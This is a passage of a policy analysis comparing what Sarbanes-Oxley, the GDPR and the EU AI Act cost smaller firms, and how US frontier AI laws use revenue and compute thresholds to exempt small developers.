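Some critics blamed Sarbanes-Oxley for the falling number of listed companies. Ewens and colleagues studied 21,066 companies with venture capital funding and estimated that 0.95% of them listed in an average year after 2000, and that 0.96% would have done so without Sarbanes-Oxley. Removing every regulatory cost in their study would have raised the figure to 1.4%, so these costs explain only 7.4% of the decline since the 1990s. The effect of Sarbanes-Oxley is so small partly because many companies that might have listed were small enough to be exempt, so the result doesn't show that the duty would have been harmless without the exemption.

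### What investors lost from the exemption

An auditor's test is meant to reduce errors in published accounts, so exempting companies from it could lead to more restatements, which are corrections to accounts already issued. According to SEC figures for 2014 to 2016, reported by GAO, 2.5% of exempt companies made a significant restatement each year, excluding newly listed ones. The rate was 2.7% for companies in the next size group, which had to have the test, and 1.5% for the largest companies. Newly listed exempt companies had a higher rate, 4.0%, but they were also younger and may have had less developed accounting systems.

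Over a longer period, exempt companies look worse. They accounted for 62% of all restatements in 2023 but make up only about half of the companies that file with the SEC. Smaller companies tend to have weaker controls anyway, so this comparison can't show how many errors an audit would have prevented. McCallen and her colleagues compared companies near the $75 million line and found no evidence that the auditor's test made accounts more reliable.

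The test also misses many problems. In a 2023 study cited by GAO, only 34% of companies whose accounts later proved unreliable had received a bad report on their controls during the period of the errors or the year before. The other 66% had received good reports, which their auditors revised once the problems were public.

Investors seem to value the information. Coates and Srinivasan describe studies in which companies that disclosed weak controls paid more to borrow and to raise money from shareholders. Research in GAO's report found that newly listed companies eligible for the 2012 exemption sold their shares at a bigger discount than similar companies had before it. But Congress relaxed several other disclosure rules at the same time, so the missing audit may explain only part of the difference.

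The clearest loss from the exemption is therefore early warning. There is little evidence that it caused many more accounting errors, perhaps partly because such harm is hard to measure. Companies record their audit fees, but the frauds that audits prevent leave no record. Coates and Srinivasan concluded that, after a decade of research, it was still unclear whether the law's benefits exceeded its costs.

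### What the GDPR cost

The GDPR applies to organisations of every size that handle the personal data of people in the EU. These organisations need a legal basis for using the data, such as consent, and must often delete it on request. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The original text relaxed the record-keeping rules for firms with fewer than 250 staff, but not if they handled personal data regularly, as most online businesses do.

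The GDPR had no useful size threshold, so economists mostly compared firms in Europe with firms elsewhere. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. After the GDPR, European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less data processing than comparable American firms. The paper estimates that firms behaved as if data had become 20% more expensive on average. Overall production costs rose by much less, because data is only one of a firm's costs.

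Much of that reduction is what lawmakers wanted. A firm that deletes old customer records it never needed complies at little cost, and its customers are safer if someone hacks it. The 20% figure measures the pressure on firms to use less data, but not what people gained from the reduction.

*The GDPR Effect* (Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared the finances of firms around the world that were more and less exposed to the European market, before and after 2018. Profits fell by 8% and sales by 2% in exposed firms. Profits at small technology companies fell by almost twice the average, while large technology companies were barely affected.

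This is the most direct evidence that the GDPR hit small firms harder. However, profits can fall for reasons other than the cost of compliance. For instance, a firm that can no longer track visitors may earn less from its advertising space, and help with legal fees would not make up for that.

### Apps, website suppliers and market concentration

The largest estimates come from the app market. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attributed the disappearance of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and found that launches of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of supply and demand, they estimated that the law would reduce both app use and the benefit people get from apps by about a third in the long run.

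Most of that loss comes from apps that were never launched. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so halving the number of attempts also removes some future successes. This argument is plausible, but it relies on the model's estimate of how good the missing apps would have been, and other changes in the app store around 2018 could also have affected the numbers. The estimate also leaves out the value of privacy. Many users would be glad to lose a torch app that sold their locations, for example. The study counts apps rather than firms, so it doesn't measure how much of the loss fell on small developers.

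Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tested the concentration claim by recording which outside suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, particularly those owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%.

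By the end of 2018 both changes had disappeared overall, although the effect lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. Small suppliers may have learned to comply, or websites may have relaxed when regulators issued few fines. If websites relaxed, the return to normal is weak evidence of what happens under a strictly enforced law.

This study supports the claim that a compliance duty can increase concentration, but mainly in the short run and in one part of the market. It also suggests that customers may have dropped small suppliers because well-known ones seemed less risky, even if the small suppliers could afford to comply.

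Some users clearly wanted the new rights under the GDPR and used them. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, studied a company that collected data from much of the online travel business. The GDPR reduced the number of consumers the company could observe by 12.5%. The remaining consumers could be tracked for longer and were worth more to advertisers, which made up for some of the income firms lost.

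### How far the findings apply to AI audits

Section 404 is the closer comparison, because it forces companies to hire outside specialists every year. Its early history suggests that the prices of the first AI audits will be a poor guide to later ones. Gao and colleagues report that when fees rose fastest, too few auditors understood section 404 and managers lacked official guidance. Skilled AI evaluators are scarce too. If a government made audits compulsory for every developer at once, small firms would have to bid against large ones for the same people. Starting with the largest developers would allow time for evaluators to learn and for prices to fall. But a delay can easily become permanent, as it did under section 404, where a few months' extra time for small companies turned into an exemption that still exists.

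AI audits may burden small firms even more than section 404 does. Large companies pay more to comply with section 404, partly because they have more controls to test. In Protiviti's survey, companies with one location spent about $700,000 on internal compliance, compared with $1.6 million for those with ten or more. The cost of auditing a single AI system barely depends on the developer's size, so small and large firms would probably pay similar amounts, at least if each has only one product.

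Exempting small companies from section 404 had mild effects, but that result is much harder to apply to AI. Investors choose whether to buy a company's shares and can pay less if they don't trust its accounts, which gives even an exempt company a reason to keep good records. A patient who gets a wrong dose from a pharmacy's AI assistant probably never chose the developer and had no chance to ask for a lower price. Exempting the developer could therefore do more harm than exempting a small listed company, even if both exemptions save the same amount in fees.

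The GDPR suggests that the evaluator's bill may be only part of the cost of an audit. European firms stored less data and may have lost advertising income, and a grant for legal advice wouldn't have changed either. Similarly, a subsidy that covers only an AI audit leaves the developer to pay for a delayed release or a removed feature. It also wouldn't help a small developer whose customers switch to a famous supplier because they think that is safer. A published audit result might help more if customers trust and understand it.

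## The EU AI Act: compliance costs and relief for smaller firms

The GDPR gave small firms almost no relief. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, offers them simpler paperwork, lower fees, smaller fines and free access to supervised testing, but it doesn't exempt them from its main duties.

How much this relief matters depends on what compliance costs. Estimates for a small company range from under €30,000 to about €400,000, mostly because only some include the cost of setting up a quality management system. All are forecasts, since the main duties don't apply until December 2027.

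### What a provider has to do

The heaviest duties fall on providers of high-risk systems. A provider is a company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as ranking job applicants, scoring people's credit or identifying people by their faces. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside assessment under EU safety law.

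Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must manage the system's risks, check its training data, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. The provider must also give customers instructions, make human oversight possible and ensure that the system is accurate, robust and secure. It needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures and responsibilities covering everything from design to complaints. After launch, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents.

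The provider also needs a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets EU legal requirements. Providers can usually do this themselves. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors (called "notified bodies" in the Act), according to the preamble of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. Even a biometrics company can assess its own systems if it follows official technical standards in full. Makers of medical devices and other regulated products follow the procedure in the safety laws for those products.

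A company that sells software for ranking job applicants therefore never has to buy an outside audit under the Act. The pharmacy assistant is harder to classify. If it only repeats the leaflets, the main duty is to tell customers they are talking to a machine. If it helps people decide on treatment, it may count as a medical device, and a notified body would probably have to assess it.

### The 2021 estimate

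Most of the published figures come from one study for the European Commission, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). It estimated the yearly cost of meeting five requirements for an average AI product that costs €170,000 to develop. The requirements cover training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy.

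They used German government tables that give a standard number of minutes for tasks such as checking data or holding meetings. The work came to 343 hours, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. They added €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's time, €5,000 for security testing and €500 for other purchases, for a total of €29,277. At the British day rates quoted earlier, €5,000 would buy less than three days of AI penetration testing.

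Dividing €29,277 by €170,000 gives 17%. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used this percentage to calculate that the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank that led the Commission's study, objected that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which it assumed to be 10% of the total. The 17% also applied in full only to firms that did not already meet any of the requirements.

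Estimates of compliance costs depend heavily on how many AI systems the rules cover and how many of the requirements firms already meet. In the upper estimate of Renda and colleagues, compliance from 2021 to 2025 would cost the EU about €31.3 billion if the rules covered every AI system and no firm already met any of them. With 10% of systems covered and an allowance for what firms already do, the cost over the same period would be €2.4 billion. For a single high-risk product, existing practice and learning would lower the yearly cost by about 36%, to roughly €18,700.

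### The €400,000 figure

The €29,277 doesn't include a quality management system. Renda and colleagues estimated separately that a new one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, argued that a quality system would cut an average SME's profits by 40%, assuming turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%. That implies a cost of €400,000, close to the €401,400 total for the highest set-up estimate and one year's maintenance.

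Most of this is a one-off cost. In the second year, the same company would pay €71,400, or about 7% of its profits.

Commission staff also disagreed with Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center for Data Innovation's study, about whether to count the quality system. Mueller included it. Commission staff replied that this would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). The Commission's argument works for a maker of medical devices, which needs a quality system anyway, but it is much weaker for a small software company. Renda and colleagues themselves say that SMEs are less likely to have one.

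But €400,000 overestimates the cost for most small firms. Renda and colleagues split the first-year cost into a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of staff. A company with 100 staff and no quality system would pay €264,400 to €401,450 to set up a system and bring one product to market. With 50 staff, it would pay €216,000 to €319,000, so halving the staff lowers the cost by only about a fifth.

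### A consultancy's model of an SME

In *The AI Act*, a paper from the consultancy Intellera, Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues (2022) modelled a larger SME with 150 staff and revenue of €23.2 million. They put its yearly compliance cost at about €4 million, €611,000, €301,200 or €229,444, depending on the method.

The €4 million comes from applying the 2021 method to the company's whole revenue. That method treats every €170,000 of revenue as a separate high-risk product, so the company would have 136 products, almost three for each of its 50 developers. Pellegrino and colleagues considered this unrealistic. Dividing the company's research and development (R&D) budget by €170,000 instead would give 20 products and a cost of €611,000.

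The €301,200 estimate adds up €146,400 for software and quality management, €138,000 for compliance work and €16,800 for an outside assessment, instead of counting products. The lowest estimate assumes that publicly funded advice centres do some of the work for free. This would save the company about €72,000, but taxpayers would cover the centres' costs for that work.

The €301,200 figure is the most believable of the four, although its inputs are weak. Compliance work is set at 4% of the R&D budget, the middle of a range from 2% to 6%. The total would be €232,000 at 2% and €370,000 at 6%. Another €75,000 is for data and AI governance software, which the Act doesn't require anyone to buy. That amount is based on market prices and experts' opinions. The remaining €71,400 is labelled as a software fee, but in the 2021 study it consists of €9,000 for an annual audit and €62,400 for oversight.

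### One company, six answers

Suppose a company with twelve staff and €1 million in revenue sells a tool for ranking job applicants. It spent €170,000 on R&D, all of it on this tool, and has no quality management system. The published methods give very different estimates of its first-year compliance costs.

| Method | What it includes | Cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renda and colleagues, per product | Five requirements | €29,277 | 3% |
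| Pellegrino and colleagues, by R&D budget | Five requirements, outside assessment | €46,077 | 5% |
| Pellegrino and colleagues, by activity | Software, quality system, compliance work, outside assessment | €170,000 | 17% |
| Pellegrino and colleagues, by revenue | Five requirements for almost six products, outside assessment | €189,000 | 19% |
| Renda and colleagues, by staff numbers | New quality and security systems, documents, audits, oversight | €179,000–256,000 | 18–26% |
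| Top of the 2021 range for quality systems | Set-up and one year's maintenance | €401,400 | 40% |

The calculation by staff numbers fits this company best, but it includes audits that a recruitment tool doesn't need. Without the audits and the notified body's review, the cost falls to between €132,000 and €188,000. Adding the €29,277 for the five requirements gives €161,000 to €217,000. This total counts some documentation and oversight twice, so the true figure on these assumptions is probably a little lower.

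The €62,400 cost of oversight matters most because it recurs every year and is no lower for smaller companies. At the study's salary rate, it would pay for almost one full-time employee. If a founder could do the job in two days a week, the company would save about €37,000 a year.

An audit subsidy would cover at most about a quarter of the company's costs. If the company sold a biometric system and needed every audit in the calculation, the audits and review would account for €47,000 to €68,000 of the €179,000 to €256,000 total. For the recruitment tool, the subsidy would pay for nothing that the law requires.

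### Are the estimates too low?

Pellegrino and colleagues think the 2021 study probably underestimates the cost because it left out risk management. The Commission's team wrote the study before the final proposal added that duty. Pellegrino and colleagues also left risk management out of their own figures, to keep them comparable with the study's.

Renda and colleagues also excluded legal advice, for which they found rates of €250 to €1,600 an hour. Forty hours would cost a small company €10,000 to €64,000. They left out the cost of delayed launches too, and warned that an extreme shortage of suitable notified bodies would push up fees in the early years.

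The outside assessment looks cheap because it is short. Of the €16,800, the notified body receives €14,400 for 49 hours of work, including 15 hours testing robustness and accuracy. The earlier estimate for red-teaming a model was sixty working days. If notified bodies decide they need anything close to that, the published figure will be far too low.

Critics also argue that more systems will count as high-risk than the Commission expected. The *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) of European start-ups put the share at 33% to 50%, compared with the Commission's 5% to 15%. The survey's figure may be too high for firms in general, because start-ups are more likely than other firms to work in areas such as health and recruitment, and respondents had a reason to stress the burden. A higher share would raise the total cost to the economy, but not the cost to a company that already knows its product is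 high-risk.

Some costs may turn out lower, because official technical standards should save firms from interpreting the law themselves and fees should fall as more assessors enter the market. Sarbanes-Oxley audit costs also fell after the first years, at least for a while. But the omissions are large enough that €29,277 is a poor guide for any small firm starting from nothing.

### Relief for small firms

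The Act requires every EU country to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, in which companies develop and test AI systems under the supervision of a public authority. In Germany, the company and the authority agree a plan, the authority helps with difficult legal questions, and an exit report records the results, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the regulator for telecoms and other networks. SMEs don't have to pay for access, apart from exceptional costs, according to the European Commission's *Article 58* page. They also get priority if they meet the entry conditions.

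Free legal guidance from the regulator could be worth tens of thousands of euros to the recruitment company. A company that follows the agreed sandbox plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith is also safe from fines under the Act. A sandbox is not an audit, though, because the regulator has no duty to red-team the system. The company also still has to pay its own engineers.

SMEs are also entitled to lower fees for conformity assessments. The European Commission's *Article 62* page lists company size and market size among the factors that should determine the reduction, but the Act sets no percentage. The reduction doesn't help firms that assess themselves. If the twelve-person company sold a biometric system and paid half price for all its audits and reviews, it would save €24,000 to €34,000.

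Simpler paperwork could save more. SMEs may submit their technical documentation on a shorter form, which the Commission must design and notified bodies must accept. They can also meet parts of the quality system requirement in a simplified way. If this halved the cost of setting up the system, the recruitment company would save €22,000 to €45,000. Nobody can check that estimate until companies have used the Commission's guidelines.

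Fines are also lower for SMEs. A large company that breaks the rules on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while the limit for an SME is whichever is lower. The recruitment company could therefore be fined no more than €30,000, far less than its likely compliance costs in the first year, so the fine alone gives it little reason to comply. An order to take the product off the market is a stronger threat, because it could force a company with only one product to close.

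### What changed in 2026

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Governments also have an extra year to open their sandboxes, until 2 August 2027. A company that joins one on that date will have four months before the Annex III duties begin.

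The Commission wanted to link the start of the duties to the arrival of technical standards. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas. Fixed dates make planning easier, but if the standards are late again, small firms will have to comply without them or hope for another delay.

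The regulation also opened the simplified quality system to all SMEs. Previously only microenterprises, with fewer than ten staff, could use it, so the twelve-person company would not have qualified. The regulation still excludes SMEs with partner or linked companies, so a start-up may lose this option if a large corporation owns 25% or more of it.

Finally, the regulation extended some of the SMEs' advantages to small mid-caps, firms that have outgrown the SME definition but have fewer than 750 staff.

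| Relief | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Short documentation form | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified quality system | Yes, without partner or linked companies | No |
| Lower limit on fines | Yes | Yes, except for prohibited uses of AI |
| Lower assessment fees | Yes | No |
| Free access to national sandboxes | Yes | No |
| Priority in national sandboxes | Yes | No |
| Priority in any EU-level sandbox | Yes | Yes |

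EU lawmakers wanted to stop firms from suddenly facing the rules for large companies once they outgrew the SME definition. This concern seems reasonable, since some companies shrank their public float to avoid an audit under Sarbanes-Oxley. The change removes part of the jump at 250 staff but creates a new one at 750. For a small mid-cap with turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules falls from €15 million to €3 million.

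The trade association ACT had called the high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies. In *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), it welcomed the regulation for addressing several of its members' concerns.

### General-purpose models

Different rules apply to developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. They can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter applies only to developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

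Developers that sign this chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. They can skip this testing if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. SMEs and small mid-caps can ask the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, for support or resources. The AI Office may help but doesn't have to, and the Code doesn't set aside any money for it.

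Few small firms will need this help, because training a model above the threshold costs millions of euros in computing alone. The thirty-person laboratory described earlier would probably stay below the threshold. It would still have to document its model and publish a summary of the training data, but it wouldn't need an outside evaluation unless the Commission decided the model posed a systemic risk anyway. The compute threshold can therefore miss a small but dangerous biology model.

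Small developers of general-purpose models also don't get the lower cap on fines. That cap applies to fines under Article 99 of the Act, but these developers are fined under Article 101, which allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, for companies of any size.

### Does the delay reduce protection?

Critics of the delay can point out that it leaves people unprotected in the meantime. If a faulty ranking tool rejects a job applicant in early 2027, the company that made it won't yet have been required to check its training data or keep logs that could show what went wrong. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records 423 votes for the regulation, 57 against and 174 abstentions, so about a third of those taking part didn't support it.

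The delay also makes an existing exemption more valuable. The high-risk duties don't apply to a system that is already on the market when they start, unless its design changes significantly. A company that launches its tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without complying, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 would have to meet every requirement. Systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption rewards firms for racing to launch early, which safety rules are meant to discourage.

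European Union lawmakers reply that the duties couldn't have worked properly in August 2026 because technical standards were late and many countries hadn't set up the authorities and assessors they needed. Companies would have spent more to meet requirements that nobody had fully explained. Existing laws on discrimination, data protection and product safety still apply, and the same regulation bans AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent.

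This is a good argument for some delay, especially for small firms that can't afford to pay lawyers to guess what the rules mean. It doesn't justify exempting a system just because it went on sale a month before the deadline. The largest companies get the same extra time, so the delay isn't really relief for small firms. Companies of every size will need assessors at the same time, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley applied to large companies first.

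The simpler paperwork is less worrying than the delay. SMEs still have to cover every element of the technical documentation, and the law requires the same level of protection however simple the quality system is. But most providers assess themselves, so their documents may be the main evidence if an authority investigates. A short form that leaves out test results would save a few days of work but make faulty products much harder to detect.

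### What public money pays for

National governments pay for the sandboxes and must give the authorities that run them enough resources, but the Act doesn't set how many companies each sandbox must accept. Public money also funds training courses, advice, document templates and an information website. EU-funded test facilities for AI have a separate budget.

The Act provides no grants for audits or red-teaming. When a high-risk system under the AI Office's supervision needs an outside assessment, the Commission arranges it, but the provider pays the notified body directly.

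The Act also does not fund the fee discounts for smaller firms. Many notified bodies are private companies, so they would have to charge large clients more or accept lower profits. When assessors are scarce, they could also prioritise clients who pay full price, so a small firm entitled to a discount might still wait months for an assessment.

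## American frontier AI laws that exempt smaller developers

American lawmakers have mostly exempted small developers, whereas the EU AI Act requires small firms to comply and gives them some help. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on "frontier" models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones, and each law puts its main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million.

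An exemption saves a small firm the whole cost of complying, including the staff time that an audit grant wouldn't cover. But lawmakers have to use revenue and training compute to decide which firms are exempt, and neither measures how dangerous a model is.

### Who the laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a company can't avoid being classed as large by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

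California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they handle catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents, and developers below the compute threshold have none. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to buy an audit, and in July 2026 California still had no law that did, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of a bill on standards for AI auditors.

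New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced this threshold with a revenue test like California's. The law applies from January 2027.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires independent yearly audits of frontier developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, written before the bill was signed). Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Illinois laws passed in the spring normally take effect the following January, so the first compulsory audits are unlikely before 2027.

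In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026 for comment before introducing a bill. Its main duties would fall on large frontier developers, again those with revenue above $500 million, which would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's main definitions largely match those in the state laws, but that it also adds a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers. A company with very little revenue could therefore train a model above the compute threshold and be exempt from even the lighter duties.

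The draft would also put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI systems, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If Congress passed it in that form, Illinois might not be able to enforce its audit requirement.

The same month, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, published a framework for federal law with a different test. It would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, and that either have more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Covered developers would have to engage an independent evaluator regularly, starting within six months of the law's enactment.

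### Three developers

Suppose three companies each train their own models.

The first is a laboratory with thirty staff, $5 million in revenue and a research budget of $15 million. Its largest model took 3 × 10^24 operations. The second has 400 staff and $200 million in revenue, but investors' money lets it spend $1.2 billion a year on AI research. Its largest model took 2 × 10^26 operations. The third earns $20 billion a year from AI, and its largest model took 5 × 10^26 operations.

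| Test | $5 million in revenue | $200 million in revenue | $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Exempt | Lighter duties | Full duties, no compulsory audit |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Exempt | Not a large developer | Full duties, no compulsory audit |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Exempt | No yearly audit | Yearly audit |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Exempt | No compulsory audit | Audit by a licensed organisation |
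| Anthropic's framework | Exempt | Outside evaluation | Outside evaluation |

The tests give different results only for the middle company. A $5 million audit would take 0.4% of its research budget, so it can clearly afford one. But it counts as small under the state laws and the federal draft, which are based on revenue. Anthropic's spending test seems better here, because an AI company can build very capable models for years before it sells much.

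A company that doesn't train models, such as the maker of the pharmacy assistant, falls outside all five. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, makes the same point about most businesses that use AI in their daily work.

### Would a 10^25 line hurt small developers?

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an appeal for federal legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and that their leaders have backed calls for a bill. The scope of any such law therefore matters more than it did when legislation was stalled.

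David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objected the same day to a threshold of 10^25 operations. He said it was about 100 times below the level of leading models, roughly 10^27, and would impose costs on smaller firms and independent developers. Rich laboratories could absorb those costs more easily and would gain an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

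Sacks would be right about a law that relied only on the compute threshold. A current AI chip can do perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 10^25 operations would take about seven million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $14 million. Many venture-backed start-ups can raise that much, and the price falls as chips improve. Under such a law, a compulsory $500,000 audit would be a serious burden for a firm with $10 million in revenue.

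But the framework that Anthropic published in June combines the compute line with a financial test. A start-up that spends $14 million on a training run and $60 million on research in total, and earns $10 million, would be exempt because it is far below both financial thresholds. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the same proposal, says the rules should apply "only" to developers that meet both parts of the test.

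Sacks made a more careful version of the argument in October, after a draft bill written by Anthropic leaked. He accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described the bill as the company's framework translated into legislative language.

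The rules would eventually reach some of today's start-ups, but only after they had stopped being small. A start-up with $20 million in revenue that tripled its sales every year would have $540 million after three years, which is above the $500 million threshold, and a $5 million audit would cost it less than 1% of that revenue. For the rules to reach "most of Silicon Valley", most companies there would have to grow past $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research, which is very unlikely.

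A future bill could drop the financial test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls his November proposals "an early outline". They cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and slower progress at the frontier. An outline like this can't settle who would have to comply, because it can omit details of the test. In June, Amodei wrote that models "above a threshold of compute" should undergo compulsory outside testing. That passage didn't mention revenue, but the framework published alongside his essay included the full test. The June framework is therefore still the best guide to whom Anthropic wants to regulate. Small developers have good reason to ask that any bill based on the November principles include the June framework's financial test.

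Sacks's comparison with 10^27 also looks out of date. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. For those models, a threshold of 10^25 is less than ten times too low, rather than a hundred times.

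Kaplan's statement creates a bigger problem for the state laws. If the company with $20 billion in revenue had trained each of its models with 8 × 10^25 operations, it wouldn't be a frontier developer under California's test and would have no duties under SB 53, however capable its models were. A company with one older model above the compute threshold still has to publish a framework, but a new and more capable model trained below the threshold isn't a "frontier model" under the law.

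The strongest reason to prefer a compute threshold of 10^25 operations with a financial test is that the lower threshold keeps the largest companies from escaping coverage, while the financial test exempts small ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the decisions California still has to get right.

### Do large laboratories want rules that hurt rivals?

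Economists have long argued that a large firm can profit from a costly rule if the rule costs its rivals more. Suppose a rule costs every developer $2 million a year. If some start-ups closed because of it and a large company picked up $20 million of their sales at a 40% margin, the company would earn an extra $8 million and be $6 million better off after paying the $2 million, even if the rule made nobody safer.

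In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or seeking rules that serve its own interests. Anthropic does have an interest in the outcome, and its support for regulation can't prove good motives.

However, an exemption removes most of the gain in this example. If the start-ups don't have to comply, none of them closes because of the rule, and the large company still pays $2 million. Proposing an exemption would therefore work against a laboratory that wanted to burden start-ups.

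The argument is stronger for companies just above the threshold. An audit programme costing $5 million would take 0.8% of revenue at a developer with $600 million, compared with 0.025% at one with $20 billion. This disadvantage is probably too small to drive anyone out of business. Duties that rose steadily with company size would reduce it, and would also weaken the incentive to stay just below the threshold. A similar incentive led some companies to shrink their public float under Sarbanes-Oxley, but few AI companies would hold back sales to avoid a 1% cost.

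Some critics accuse Anthropic of nearly the opposite fault. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the leaked bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act from Obernolte and Trahan and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim thinks Anthropic put its business interests ahead of safety. If so, the company was trying to lower its own costs, and a weak rule would do little to hinder competitors. A large company could still want duties that it already meets voluntarily, because only its rivals would have to change. Checking this requires comparing each proposed duty with what each covered company already does, and the revenue threshold alone doesn't provide that information.

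Many founders and investors would prefer no regulation at all. At San Francisco's Tech Week in October 2026, they were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026). Their reaction is weak evidence of how an exemption would help them, because they were welcoming the absence of rules for everyone.

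Smaller developers worry more specifically that these laws will harm them indirectly. In 2024 Y Combinator, an investor in early-stage start-ups, organised opposition to SB 1047, a California bill aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. Most of the founders it backed didn't train such models, but many built products on open models from larger companies. They feared that requiring a shutdown switch would stop those companies from releasing the models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

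The founders' concern was reasonable, because an exemption does not protect against this. SB 53 threatens open models much less, because it requires large developers to publish and report, not to keep control of every copy of a model. Yearly audits could raise the price of renting a model, but only slightly. If a $5 million audit programme covered $20 billion in sales and the developer passed on the full cost, a start-up that spends $100,000 a year on a rented model would pay an extra $25.

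### How risky are exempt developers?

An exemption for small developers makes sense if their models are less dangerous or if others can catch the problems. In his veto message, Newsom argued that small specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones SB 1047 targeted. Later evidence supports his argument about the models' capabilities but is less clear about actual harm.

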